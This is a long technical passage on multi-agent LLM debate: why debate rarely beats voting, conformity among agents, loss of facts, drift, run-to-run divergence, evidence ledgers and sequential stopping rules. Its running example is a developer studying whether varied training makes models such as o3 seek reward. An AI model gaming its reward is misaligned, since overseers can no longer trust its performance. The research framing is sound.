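Take a question whose right answer is "yes", and an agent with a weight of 3 on "yes" and 2 on "no". Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It now hears one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer says "yes", the weights become 4 and 2, and the agent's belief rises to 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer says "no", the weights become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5. The expected belief after the exchange is

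0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale: its expected next value, given its history, equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer behaves this way in every round, provided that the average belief of the agents it reads equals its own. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when the agents form a line and each reads only its neighbours. In the experiments, the accuracy of the average agent stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

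Evidence can be useful even when an agent's belief follows a martingale. In the earlier replication example, two "yes" verdicts gave a belief of 0.845, and the agent expects its belief to average 0.845 after a third verdict too. But if "yes" is true, the third verdict raises the belief to 0.859 on average, because a replication gives the right answer 70% of the time whatever the agent believes. In the debate model, belief in the truth does not rise on average, because the peers' answers reflect only what all the agents already believed.

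### What a stopping rule can do in that model

The optional stopping theorem extends the one-round result to any stopping rule that uses only what has already happened and is certain to stop eventually. If a martingale stays between fixed limits, as a probability does, its expected value when the rule stops equals its starting value.

Suppose the harness stops as soon as the agent's belief reaches 0.667, and otherwise lets it hear one more answer. In 60% of debates the belief reaches 0.667 at once. In the other 40% the weights are 3 and 3, so the next answer moves the belief to 4/7 or 3/7 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. Over all the debates, the expected belief is again 0.6. The lower average in the remaining debates cancels the gain in those that stopped early, so the rule would seem to work only to someone who left the remaining debates out.

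If debates followed this model, no consensus threshold, judge or moderator could raise an agent's expected belief in the truth. A stopping rule could only save tokens, and holding no debate would save the most.

### Why the vote can get worse when the agents do not

The theorem is about one agent's belief, but the harness usually reports the group's vote, and the vote's accuracy can change even when the agents' average accuracy does not. Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Their first answers are independent, so a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. All five then read the five answers, add them to their weights and answer again. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote's accuracy falls to 66.7%.

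This happens because all the agents update on the same first answers, which makes their errors correlated. If only one of the five said "yes", every agent's belief in "yes" drops to 0.4, and a vote cannot average out the shared error. But if the agents start with weights of 2 and 3, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the same exchange raises the vote's accuracy from 0.317 to 0.333. The martingale result therefore doesn't settle whether debate helps a group that votes.

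*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found a similar gap between agents and teams in real debates. The study ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds, the first of which was each agent's independent answer. In the debate condition, each agent then read the answers, reasoning and stated confidence of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any effect came from the relevant content or just from having more text to read. The table shows how often the team's final vote was right.

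| Model and questions | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

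Self-correction beat debate in every row, although the Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, by Bertalanič and Fortuna's count. The most dramatic result, Ministral's collapse in mathematics, is probably weak evidence about debate itself, because the experiment limited each mathematics reply to 350 tokens. Reading the peers' arguments made Ministral write longer replies, and many ran out of space before giving a usable answer.

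The Qwen result in mathematics is more informative. The average agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after self-correction, but the agents' vote was less accurate after debate than after self-correction. Llama showed the same pattern in mathematics, with 36.9% for the average agent after debate and 32.2% after self-correction. Voting added 7 to 9 points to the accuracy of the self-correcting agents, but less than 3 points to that of the debating agents.

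The pattern also appears with a stronger model. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents. Where the first answers differed, each agent answered again, either after reconsidering alone or after reading the others' answers and reasoning. On those questions, agents were right on average 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, compared with 76.22% for the first answers. Debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

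### How many opinions a consensus contains

In October 2026, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured directly how far debate makes agents fail together. They ran three agents on each question, with three small models and a control in which the agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. If ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, then three agents are worth

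n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. The formula gives 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

On questions where the first answers differed, three agents that debated for twelve rounds were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9. The agents that reconsidered alone were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reconsidered alone.

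After three rounds of debate, these groups were 1.2 points more accurate than their initial vote for two of the models, and an inconclusive 0.5 points more accurate for the third. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after solitary reflection. This matters because many stopping rules end a debate when the agents are unanimous. A person who sees three agents agree after a long debate should give their agreement about as much weight as one agent's opinion.

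Most of this consensus came from the agents' starting positions. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. In those cases, a vote before the debate would have given the same answer.

### What can tilt a debate towards the truth

In the neutral model, right and wrong answers have equal influence on whoever reads them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, build on that model to show that beliefs can drift towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and right answers tend to be more confident. Suppose, in the small case above, that a right answer adds 2 to its weight and a wrong one adds 1. The agent's belief then rises to 5/7 with probability 0.6 or falls to 1/2 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.629. If wrong answers add 2 and right ones add 1,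 the average is 0.571.

Small models' stated confidence is not useful without training. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics debates, the Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100, and their confidence was only 2.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 3.4 points after self-correction, so debate made the signal slightly weaker. Zhu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train their agents to state confidence that matches their accuracy and to take other agents' confidence into account. This training needs questions with known answers, so what the agents learn from school problems might not carry over to a question about reward-seeking.

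Their harness also collects more first answers than the debate needs and keeps a set with as many different answers as possible, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right one. Across six reasoning benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote. The theoretical case for varied starting answers assumes that debates starting with more distinct answers succeed at least as often, which may not hold. For example, if eight of ten samples gave the same answer and the debate opens with one agent for each distinct answer, the starting answers no longer show that most samples agreed.

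Criticism can also favour the truth, since a sound argument should be harder to refute than a faulty one. The evidence for this in current debates is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that, for the same number of supporters, GPT-4o agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one more readily than the reverse (33.1% against 24.4% when they saw only the peers' answers). But the number of supporters mattered much more. When the researchers showed each agent four constructed peer answers, its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If the agents had mainly judged the answers on their merits, a single correct peer would have made more difference.

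Debate could improve substantially with a reliable way to check answers. Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 0.71 to 0.83, well above the vote. That version needs the answer key, so it shows only the potential gain. On problems where a program can check the answer, a proof checker or software tests could serve a similar purpose. When the researchers used the majority's answer in place of the key, accuracy reached at most about 0.763, slightly below the plain vote.

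Research agents may also hold different evidence, which benchmark agents usually don't. Suppose one of five agents has run an experiment that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and each of the others has independent evidence that is right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 78.6% of the time. If the agents tell one another how strong their evidence is, they should always follow the experiment, because even four contrary results from the weaker evidence would not outweigh it. They would then be right 90% of the time. An exchange can therefore improve on a vote, which ignores the strength of each agent's evidence. The experiments above could hardly detect this benefit, since they gave every agent the same question and no separate evidence.

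### Mixed teams, more agents and longer debates

Combining different models is an obvious way to make agents less alike. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, voting on its first answers and again after two rounds of debate, with five repetitions.

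Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, all ten teams lost accuracy. The largest fall was on the exam questions of MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents went from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics, debate raised accuracy for six of the ten teams. Many of the changes were one or two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

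Debate raised the MMLU accuracy of the team with one agent of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4%, one of the largest gains in the experiment. But GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on its own. Comparing only the votes before and after debate would make debate look like a success, even though dropping the two weaker agents would have helped far more.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broad comparison most favourable to debate. It tested several debate methods on thirteen datasets, some with images. On average across the text datasets, debate in the style of Du and colleagues beat a vote among five independent answers for four of five models, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points and with many more tokens. A method that required agents to oppose each other did much worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for one agent answering directly.

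Extra rounds brought little benefit in their tests, while extra agents generally helped. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on a mathematics benchmark and from 66.6% to 70.2% on one with diagrams. But some larger teams did worse than smaller ones, and each score rests on only 500 questions, so the evidence for adding agents is suggestive at best. It does fit how voting works, since each new agent adds an independent answer, while in an extra round the agents only reread the existing answers.

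Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but the final step failed to select it. A better stopping rule would do little for the 65, but it might correct some of the 17 if it ended the debate while the right answer had the most support.

### Conformity and justified changes of mind

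Some measures of conformity do not distinguish agents that found a mistake from agents that merely followed their peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time, but that figure includes cases where they were right to do so.

Hao and colleagues separate the causes of changed answers by having the same agent reconsider the same first answer under several conditions. In one, the agent reconsiders alone; in another, it sees only the other agents' answers; in a third, it also sees their reasoning. Across 5,200 cases in which the group had disagreed, the agent changed its answer 37% of the time when it reconsidered alone. Without this control, researchers would have attributed many of these changes to the other agents.

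Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer after seeing answers without any reasons. This is conformity in a fairly strict sense, because the agents had only others' answers to go on. It was not especially harmful, since 349 of the 960 switches went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

A further 487 agents resisted the bare answers and changed only after reading the reasoning. Of these, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right, so a plausible argument can mislead an agent that bare answers did not sway. In a separate test on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, the model adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when a peer only stated it and 87% when the peer gave a convincing but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were less easily swayed, but false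 explanations increased their error rates too.

Telling agents to resist switching answers is not enough by itself. Hao and colleagues prompted agents to think independently, targeting those most likely to switch. Both harmful and helpful switches became less common, and accuracy did not detectably improve. When Wynn and colleagues promised their agents a payoff for each correct answer, the agents in many cases abandoned correct answers more often.

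An agent's written reasoning is not a dependable guide to why it changed its answer either. Batra and colleagues made agents that were about to change their answers respond immediately after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of cases, the agent already gave the answer it would later argue for, compared with 13% to 35% when it had been reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore come after the decision. The decision may still be good, since a model can take in a good argument as it reads.

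An agent that gives in may also keep traces of its earlier view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then insisted on a wrong city. In three of four models, agents that repeated the wrong answer still clearly represented the original country in their internal activity. The researchers do not call this a belief, and the model could have worked out the country again from the question. In one small model, agents gave in 8% of the time when they could see their own first answer and 89% of the time when it was hidden. A harness should therefore show each agent its own first answer throughout the debate and save that answer for whoever reads the result.

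### How far these results reach

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and even GPT-4o is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger agents might judge arguments better, but larger models do not necessarily conform less. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the most common answer at a rate of 95.4%, the highest they recorded. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, which might respond differently to their peers.

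Nearly all the questions also had a known answer, which was either one of a few options or a single number. If five agents each write a report, a program cannot count the reports as votes, so someone has to combine them, and discussion is one way to do that. Choi and colleagues ran one small test on free text, in which agents debated their summaries of 30 news articles. Over three rounds, a standard score for word overlap with a reference summary barely changed. The score is a weak measure of whether the summaries were sound, and it could miss facts that the agents dropped during the debate.

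These results make it unsafe to assume that a discussion helps, or that a fourth round will help because the first one did. They do not show that five capable agents with different evidence should never discuss a research question.

### Comparing the alternatives before writing a rule

Before working on a stopping rule, a designer can run a fairly simple experiment to find out whether to hold a debate and for how many rounds. The experiment needs questions that resemble the open ones but now have answers. The developer with the wider training mix, for example, could ask the agents to predict the outcomes of training experiments whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, while keeping those results out of their reach. The agents should have the same tools and division of evidence as in real use.

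The harness first collects independent answers. It then runs a vote, one or more rounds of self-revision, and a debate, each starting from those answers, and records the group's result after every round. The comparison should also include the strongest agent working alone, as the results from mixed teams showed.

Each method should have the same token budget. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, one answer took about 700 tokens and the debate averaged 7,019 per question, so a fair comparison would use a vote among ten answers, but the experiment used five. The tokens saved by using self-revision instead of debate can likewise go to more agents or another pass.

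The designer should count both the answers that debate corrects and those it makes wrong, because the two can largely cancel out. Hao and colleagues found that 107 group answers changed from wrong to right between self-revision and debate, and 107 changed from right to wrong. When two methods differ on about 4% of questions, as they did there, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a test with 100 questions and about 1.3 for one with 1,000. A small test can therefore detect serious harm, but it cannot confirm a gain of one point.

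The round-by-round record also shows the highest accuracy that any rule could reach by stopping a debate and reporting the group's current answer. This ceiling is the share of questions on which the group was right after at least one round, counting the vote before the debate as a round. A real rule will do worse because it cannot use hindsight. If the ceiling is barely above the accuracy of a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute, there is no point in designing a stopping rule for that debate.

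If debate is worthwhile, it may be so only on some questions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agents disagreed at the start on just 21% of questions, and the harness ran a second round only on those. Skipping the unanimous cases leaves shared mistakes uncorrected, but agents with no correct peer rarely found the right answer in that experiment anyway. The tokens would probably be more useful in a search for new evidence.

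## What long discussions do when there is no answer key

When five agents discuss whether varied training makes a model seek reward, nobody can grade their answers after each round. But the harness can check which of the original facts the agents still use, which claims are new, whether anyone still holds the minority position, whether the agents are still addressing the question, and whether a second run reaches the same conclusion. These checks don't measure accuracy, but they can reveal problems that a reader would miss by seeing only a confident final answer.

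### Which facts survive

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different facts about a contested question and checked which facts still appeared in their messages after each round. They used 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, chosen because readers disagreed about them, and 1,044 news stories likely to divide opinion. In one dilemma, the poster has repeatedly reminded a boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday, and asks whether it would be wrong to stop reminding him and travel alone.

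GPT-5 broke each text into short, separate facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story, and marked those that could change the judgement as critical. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. It wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts, then took part in three rounds of discussion. The researchers compared a fully connected group, in which every agent read all the others, with a chain, in which each agent read only its neighbours, and a branching tree. A fact counted as retained if at least one agent still expressed it.

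The table gives the share of critical facts retained in the fully connected groups.

| Model and material | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 0.790 | 0.601 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4.1, news | 0.659 | 0.435 | 0.322 |
| Gemini-3, dilemmas | 0.929 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Gemini-3, news | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| Qwen-3.5, dilemmas | 0.952 | 0.852 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-3.5, news | 0.924 | 0.800 | 0.715 |

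With GPT-4.1, the chain and the tree did worse still, falling from about 0.8 to about 0.35 on the dilemmas. Gemini-3 and Qwen-3.5 held up much better, keeping about 0.77 of the critical facts on the dilemmas in every structure, probably because GPT-4.1 compresses text more. When asked to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen-3.5 133 and Gemini-3 146. The researchers did not test whether this caused the difference. A team that mixed the three models ended at 0.598 on the news stories, below what Gemini-3 or Qwen-3.5 kept without the others.

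Most of the loss came from agents reading each other's posts. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's, the share of critical news facts in their posts fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 in the full discussion. The instructions probably contributed too. In later rounds, each agent had to write a single paragraph and could see its own last post and the others' posts, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact had disappeared from every post, no agent could look it up again. Agents that can reopen their sources might lose much less.

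Some loss is harmless, since any good summary leaves things out. To see whether the loss mattered here, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a reader a seriously wrong impression. For the dilemmas, the share of fact sets it judged misleading rose from 31% after the first round to 65% after the third. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones. In the reward-seeking discussion, the agents might remember the headline result, that o3 sought reward more as training went on, but forget the qualification the developer needs more, that the comparison did not separate longer training from more varied training.

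The researchers also report retention for individual agents, which fell much further but is hard to interpret. They divide the number of facts an agent has kept by the number it either started with or now expresses. An agent that keeps its four original facts and learns four more from the others scores 0.5, as if it had lost half of what it knew.

### Whether disagreement survives

Wan and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of agents holding each position. With five agents, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and unanimity gives 0. Among GPT-4.1 agents, entropy fell steadily over the rounds while the facts were disappearing. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts they retained. A lasting minority therefore does not guarantee that the evidence behind its position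 is still in the discussion.

A minority can also sway a group when it is wrong. In another test, the researchers gave one agent a fabricated claim about a news story and gave the other agents true facts. The fabrication appeared in 59% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every fabrication when it had the whole article.

Other measures assess how agents influence one another. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) scores whether agents change position for stated reasons, whether they move towards the others, whether one agent dominates, and whether agreement develops gradually. In debates about city planning and politics, the average of these scores correctly predicted which debate human judges preferred in 70% to 75% of pairs. The number of rounds and the presence of consensus did so in only 49% to 57%,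 where chance would give 50%.

This match arises partly because the researchers had asked the judges to look for engagement, responsiveness and fair influence. The scores also suit stakeholders with equal standing better than researchers with unequal evidence. If one agent has run the decisive experiment, the others should defer to that agent, but doing so would worsen the debate's score on a measure of domination.

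### New claims and shared claims

A discussion can lose facts and gain claims at the same time. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tracked both in discussions of 40 short news cases among five GPT-4o-mini agents. They used a language model to split every statement into single claims. To measure convergence, they matched each agent's claims with the closest claims from every other agent, multiplied each pair's similarity by how much the two agents agreed in their view of the claim, and averaged the results. A claim with no counterpart counted as zero. They also counted the group's distinct claims and measured how much of the original news remained.

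One study compared a relay, in which agents' contributions pass along separate paths, with three methods that repeatedly pool the contributions. All groups started with a convergence score of about 0.36. After four stages, the pooled groups averaged 0.63 and the relay groups 0.29. Meanwhile, the number of distinct claims fell by 35% in the pooled groups and rose by 13% in the relay groups. The pooled agents agreed more partly because they were discussing fewer claims. A rule that stops agents only when they converge might never end a relay discussion, simply because of who reads whose messages.

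New claims are no better as a reason to continue. About 90% of the claims went beyond the original news, and the measure doesn't distinguish insights from guesses or fabrications. Instructions can also raise the count. Policy Delphi is a consultation method designed to bring out opposing views. When Jiang and colleagues added its special instructions to its basic structure, the average number of distinct claims rose from 10.6 to 16.5, but the share of the original news that agents retained fell from 0.68 to 0.55.

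### Drifting away from the question

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what they call problem drift in debates among three agents over seven turns. They define drift by its effect on the answer. If M is the score of the group's answer against a known solution, the change in round r is

FOCUS = M(answer after round r) − M(answer after round r − 1)

and a debate drifts when these changes add up to a loss. On reasoning and knowledge questions, 7% to 16% of debates drifted at some point. On summaries, paraphrases and translations, 75% to 89% did, but the researchers scored those by similarity to a reference text, so harmless rewording could count as drift. Recovery was uncommon, ranging from 9% of the drifting translation debates to 45% of those about ethics.

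Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and often found several faults in one excerpt. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45, and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 involved a failure to follow the task, which includes going off topic. Most of the agents, then, had stayed on topic but run out of useful things to say, and many kept making small changes that made the answer worse.

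Measuring drift by score requires an answer key, so Becker and colleagues also tested a judge model that saw only two consecutive solutions. It caught 57% of drift cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its error rates imply that only about one in forty of the cases it judged involved drift, so false alarms outnumbered correct ones. Such a judge might be good enough to trigger a second attempt at a turn, which takes little compute, but its alarms would be a poor reason to end a discussion.

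The developer's agents could also drift off the question without failing a loose check for relevance. They might argue carefully about whether o3 seeks reward at all, which sounds relevant, but the developer's choice depends on whether *variety* increases reward-seeking.

### Whether a second run agrees

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so that repeated runs produced identical transcripts, and prepared 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting. Across versions, the committees' preferences diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. When the same agents judged the questions independently, their recommendations were often less sensitive to these changes.

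Commercial models gave different results from run to run even with the same wording and the adjustable randomness set to zero. On a health question, the fitted growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when five agents with no assigned roles all used the same model, and about fivefold when they used a mixture of models.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) traced how such a difference can begin. In this second experiment, five agents chose among three designs for universal health coverage under a spending limit, again over 20 rounds. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token. The researchers disturbed its internal state while it was producing a single token, then checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 11.8% of trials where the two leading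 candidates had been close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the leader was well ahead.

The researchers continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The text remained different in all 15, a preference or decision changed in four, and three ended with a different final decision. Undisturbed continuations matched the original exactly. The researchers selected these cases and some of the disturbances were large, so three in fifteen is not a rate to expect in practice. Still, the three cases show that a difference starting at one token can change a committee's final recommendation.

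An exact replay is therefore a poor test of a conclusion, and a harness should reword the question before running the discussion again. It should also repeat the discussion more than once. If a committee recommends one option 60% of the time and another 40%, two independent runs agree 52% of the time, while five runs all agree only about 9% of the time. Even five matching runs may share a mistake, since they use the same models and sources.

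Shimao and colleagues found that showing agents three earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios they tested. A shorter memory would probably also make the agents lose facts faster, unless the harness stores those facts elsewhere.

### Passing contradictions to the agents

If a shared memory holds two conflicting facts but returns only one, the agents don't see the conflict and can't discuss it. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* with DebateGraph, a memory system that stores facts from long conversations with their sources and dates. For 122 questions, they planted a false fact that contradicted the true one and carried a later date. The memory then gave three agents either its top-ranked version or all the versions with their sources, and the agents debated the answer.

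Passing on the contradictions raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456. The planted fact succeeded on 7 questions, down from 22. Token use rose only slightly, from 11,318 to about 11,550 per question.

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. The memory ranked recent facts higher, which helped the false fact because it had the later date, and a better ranking might narrow the gap. Under the limit on retrieved facts that the researchers set in advance, most of the planted contradictions never reached the agents, and the gain on the affected questions was only 0.084. All the runs used one model, and giving the agents the entire conversation was still more accurate, though it used about thirteen times as many tokens. Still, the result is a good reason not to let a memory system settle disputes by a simple rule when the agents could examine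 them.

### Keeping a ledger outside the conversation

Wan and colleagues suggest shared evidence ledgers as a remedy for lost facts, and several systems already have something similar. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a record of research tasks that ordinary software keeps outside the agents' conversation and only a coordinating agent may change. In *BoardroomAI* (2026), an entry counts as evidence only if it has a source, a retrieval time and a fingerprint of the content. A rebuttal normally marks a claim as contested, and repeating a claim never makes it evidence. This matters because agents in a debate constantly repeat one another. In a test reported in *Belief Engine* (2026), an agent's position did not change when equivalent evidence appeared three or five times in a system that removed duplicates.

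For the reward-seeking question, a ledger might begin like this.

| Entry | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The reward-seeking gap in o3 grew from 16 to 78 points during training | Evidence, from Højmark and colleagues | Source checked |
| Olmo 3 showed no such effect | Evidence, from vigji | Source checked |
| More varied training makes reward-seeking more common | Claim, with support from the toy model in *Physics of RL* | Contested |
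| The o3 comparison does not separate variety from length | Objection to using the o3 result as support | Live |
| Do ten task families produce more reward-seeking than one, at equal training length? | Open question | No evidence yet |

If one agent rereads the o3 result in the next round and changes sides, the vote goes from three-to-two to four-to-one, but the ledger stays the same. That is a reason to end the debate and spend the money on the experiment in the last row. A round would be worth running, even if the vote stayed at three to two, if an agent pointed out that vigji did not vary the mix of tasks either. The Olmo result would then no longer count against the claim about variety, and the agents would have one less thing to argue about.

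The harness should count only changes that could affect whether the developer builds the tests, because agents can always produce more claims. Removing an unfounded claim can be as useful as adding a sound one.

Some systems use the ledger to decide when to stop. In *TumorBoard* (2026), a design for medical decisions, the debate ends when no high-risk contradiction remains unresolved or the budget runs out. The system also rejects circular support, in which a claim ends up as evidence for itself. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), an unresolved conflict blocks an answer. On an open research question, that rule could block every report, since the conflict may be the main finding. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) offers a better fit because agents must return to each recorded uncertainty but may leave it open if they accept that it limits their position.

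Ledger entries should include the original passage as well as a summary. Khan and colleagues found that agents did poorly with facts reduced to short subject–relation–object statements. Raising the share of relevant evidence in that form from 30% to 76% left F1 almost unchanged, at 0.155. Verbatim passages gave an F1 of 0.304 with only half of the relevant evidence. The ledger should also keep each agent's position and reasons, so that a minority view remains available after its last supporter gives in.

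### What a ledger leaves open

Software can reliably record sources, dates and changes of status. A person or a model still has to decide whether two claims are the same, whether a passage supports a claim, and whether a reply answers an objection. If a model decides, a persuasive but false reply can lead it to close a sound objection. People find some of these decisions difficult too. When Wan and colleagues asked three annotators which facts were critical, the annotators agreed only moderately.

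Above all, a ledger does not establish that a claim is true. Khan and colleagues tried to keep false facts out of their system's memory by checking how well each new fact fitted those already stored. The filter rejected only 3 of 122 planted falsehoods, because all the falsehoods used familiar names, and the filter lowered F1 by 0.075 when contradictions could reach the agents. A ledger also has no entry for evidence that nobody has found, and two entries that look independent may rest on the same faulty code. If the method used to measure reward-seeking in o3 had a flaw that none of the five agents noticed, the entry would keep its source and its checked status and remain unchanged round after round.

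## Stopping when the agents agree

Keeping a ledger takes work, and many debate systems use the simpler rule of stopping as soon as the agents agree. The harness then has to check for agreement after every round, and each additional check makes it more likely that the agents will agree by chance at one of them.

### The problem with repeated looks

Medical statisticians have calculated the size of this effect for clinical trials. Suppose researchers compare two equally good treatments using a test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. If they run the test at five equally spaced points in the trial and stop at the first positive result, they will report a false difference about 14% of the time. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rate for other numbers of tests, and the stricter significance level each test needs to bring the overall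 error rate back to 5%.

| Number of looks | Overall error with a 5% test at each look | Level per look for an overall error of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The chance of a false positive grows with each look at the data, and someone who could keep looking forever would be certain to find a difference, even if none existed. Pocock applies the correction to a lymphoma trial with five looks. The last comparison of two drug combinations was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the corrected 1.58% level, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

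Five tests on separate data would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The figure for a trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients. Checks on a debate overlap too, since most agents keep their positions from one round to the next. But a designer cannot look up the correction for a debate in a table like this one, because nobody knows how often a single check counts a temporary agreement as a settled one.

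### Wald's test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test designed for checking after every observation, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two exact hypotheses, H₀ and H₁. For each observation x, the researcher calculates how many times more probable x is under H₁ than under H₀, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total:

Λ = Σ log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

Sampling stops in favour of H₁ when Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α), and in favour of H₀ when Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted risk of wrongly choosing H₁, and β is the accepted risk of wrongly choosing H₀. If both are 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94, so sampling continues until the data are at least 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

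In the earlier example, each replication gives the right answer 70% of the time. A "yes" adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and a "no" subtracts the same amount, so the test stops when one answer leads by four. The test is right 96.7% of the time and takes 9.3 replications on average. If the agents fixed the number of replications in advance, they would need 19 to be equally accurate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

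The test takes the error rates as given, whereas the earlier calculation derived the best lead from the stakes and the cost (five for a $1,000 decision, two for a $100 one). It also assumes that the observations are independent and that both distributions are known and fixed before sampling begins. These assumptions are reasonable for replications of an experiment but problematic in a debate.

### Planned looks and running bets

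Clinical researchers usually divide the allowed false-positive rate among a few planned looks at the data. Pocock's method uses the same significance level at each look. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes an alternative by O'Brien and Fleming, which makes early stopping harder. With five looks, their method requires significance at about the 0.0005% level at the first look but only about the 4.1% level at the last. Their method would suit agents that run an expensive training experiment in five batches, because they know the number of looks in advance and have good reason to distrust a result from the first batch alone.

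Anytime-valid tests need no schedule. They rest on e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model answers "yes" to a question at most half the time. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each new answer, bets 40% of their current money at even odds that it will be "yes". A "yes" multiplies the money by 1.4 and a "no" multiplies it by 0.6, so nine "yes" answers in a row would turn $1 into more than $20.

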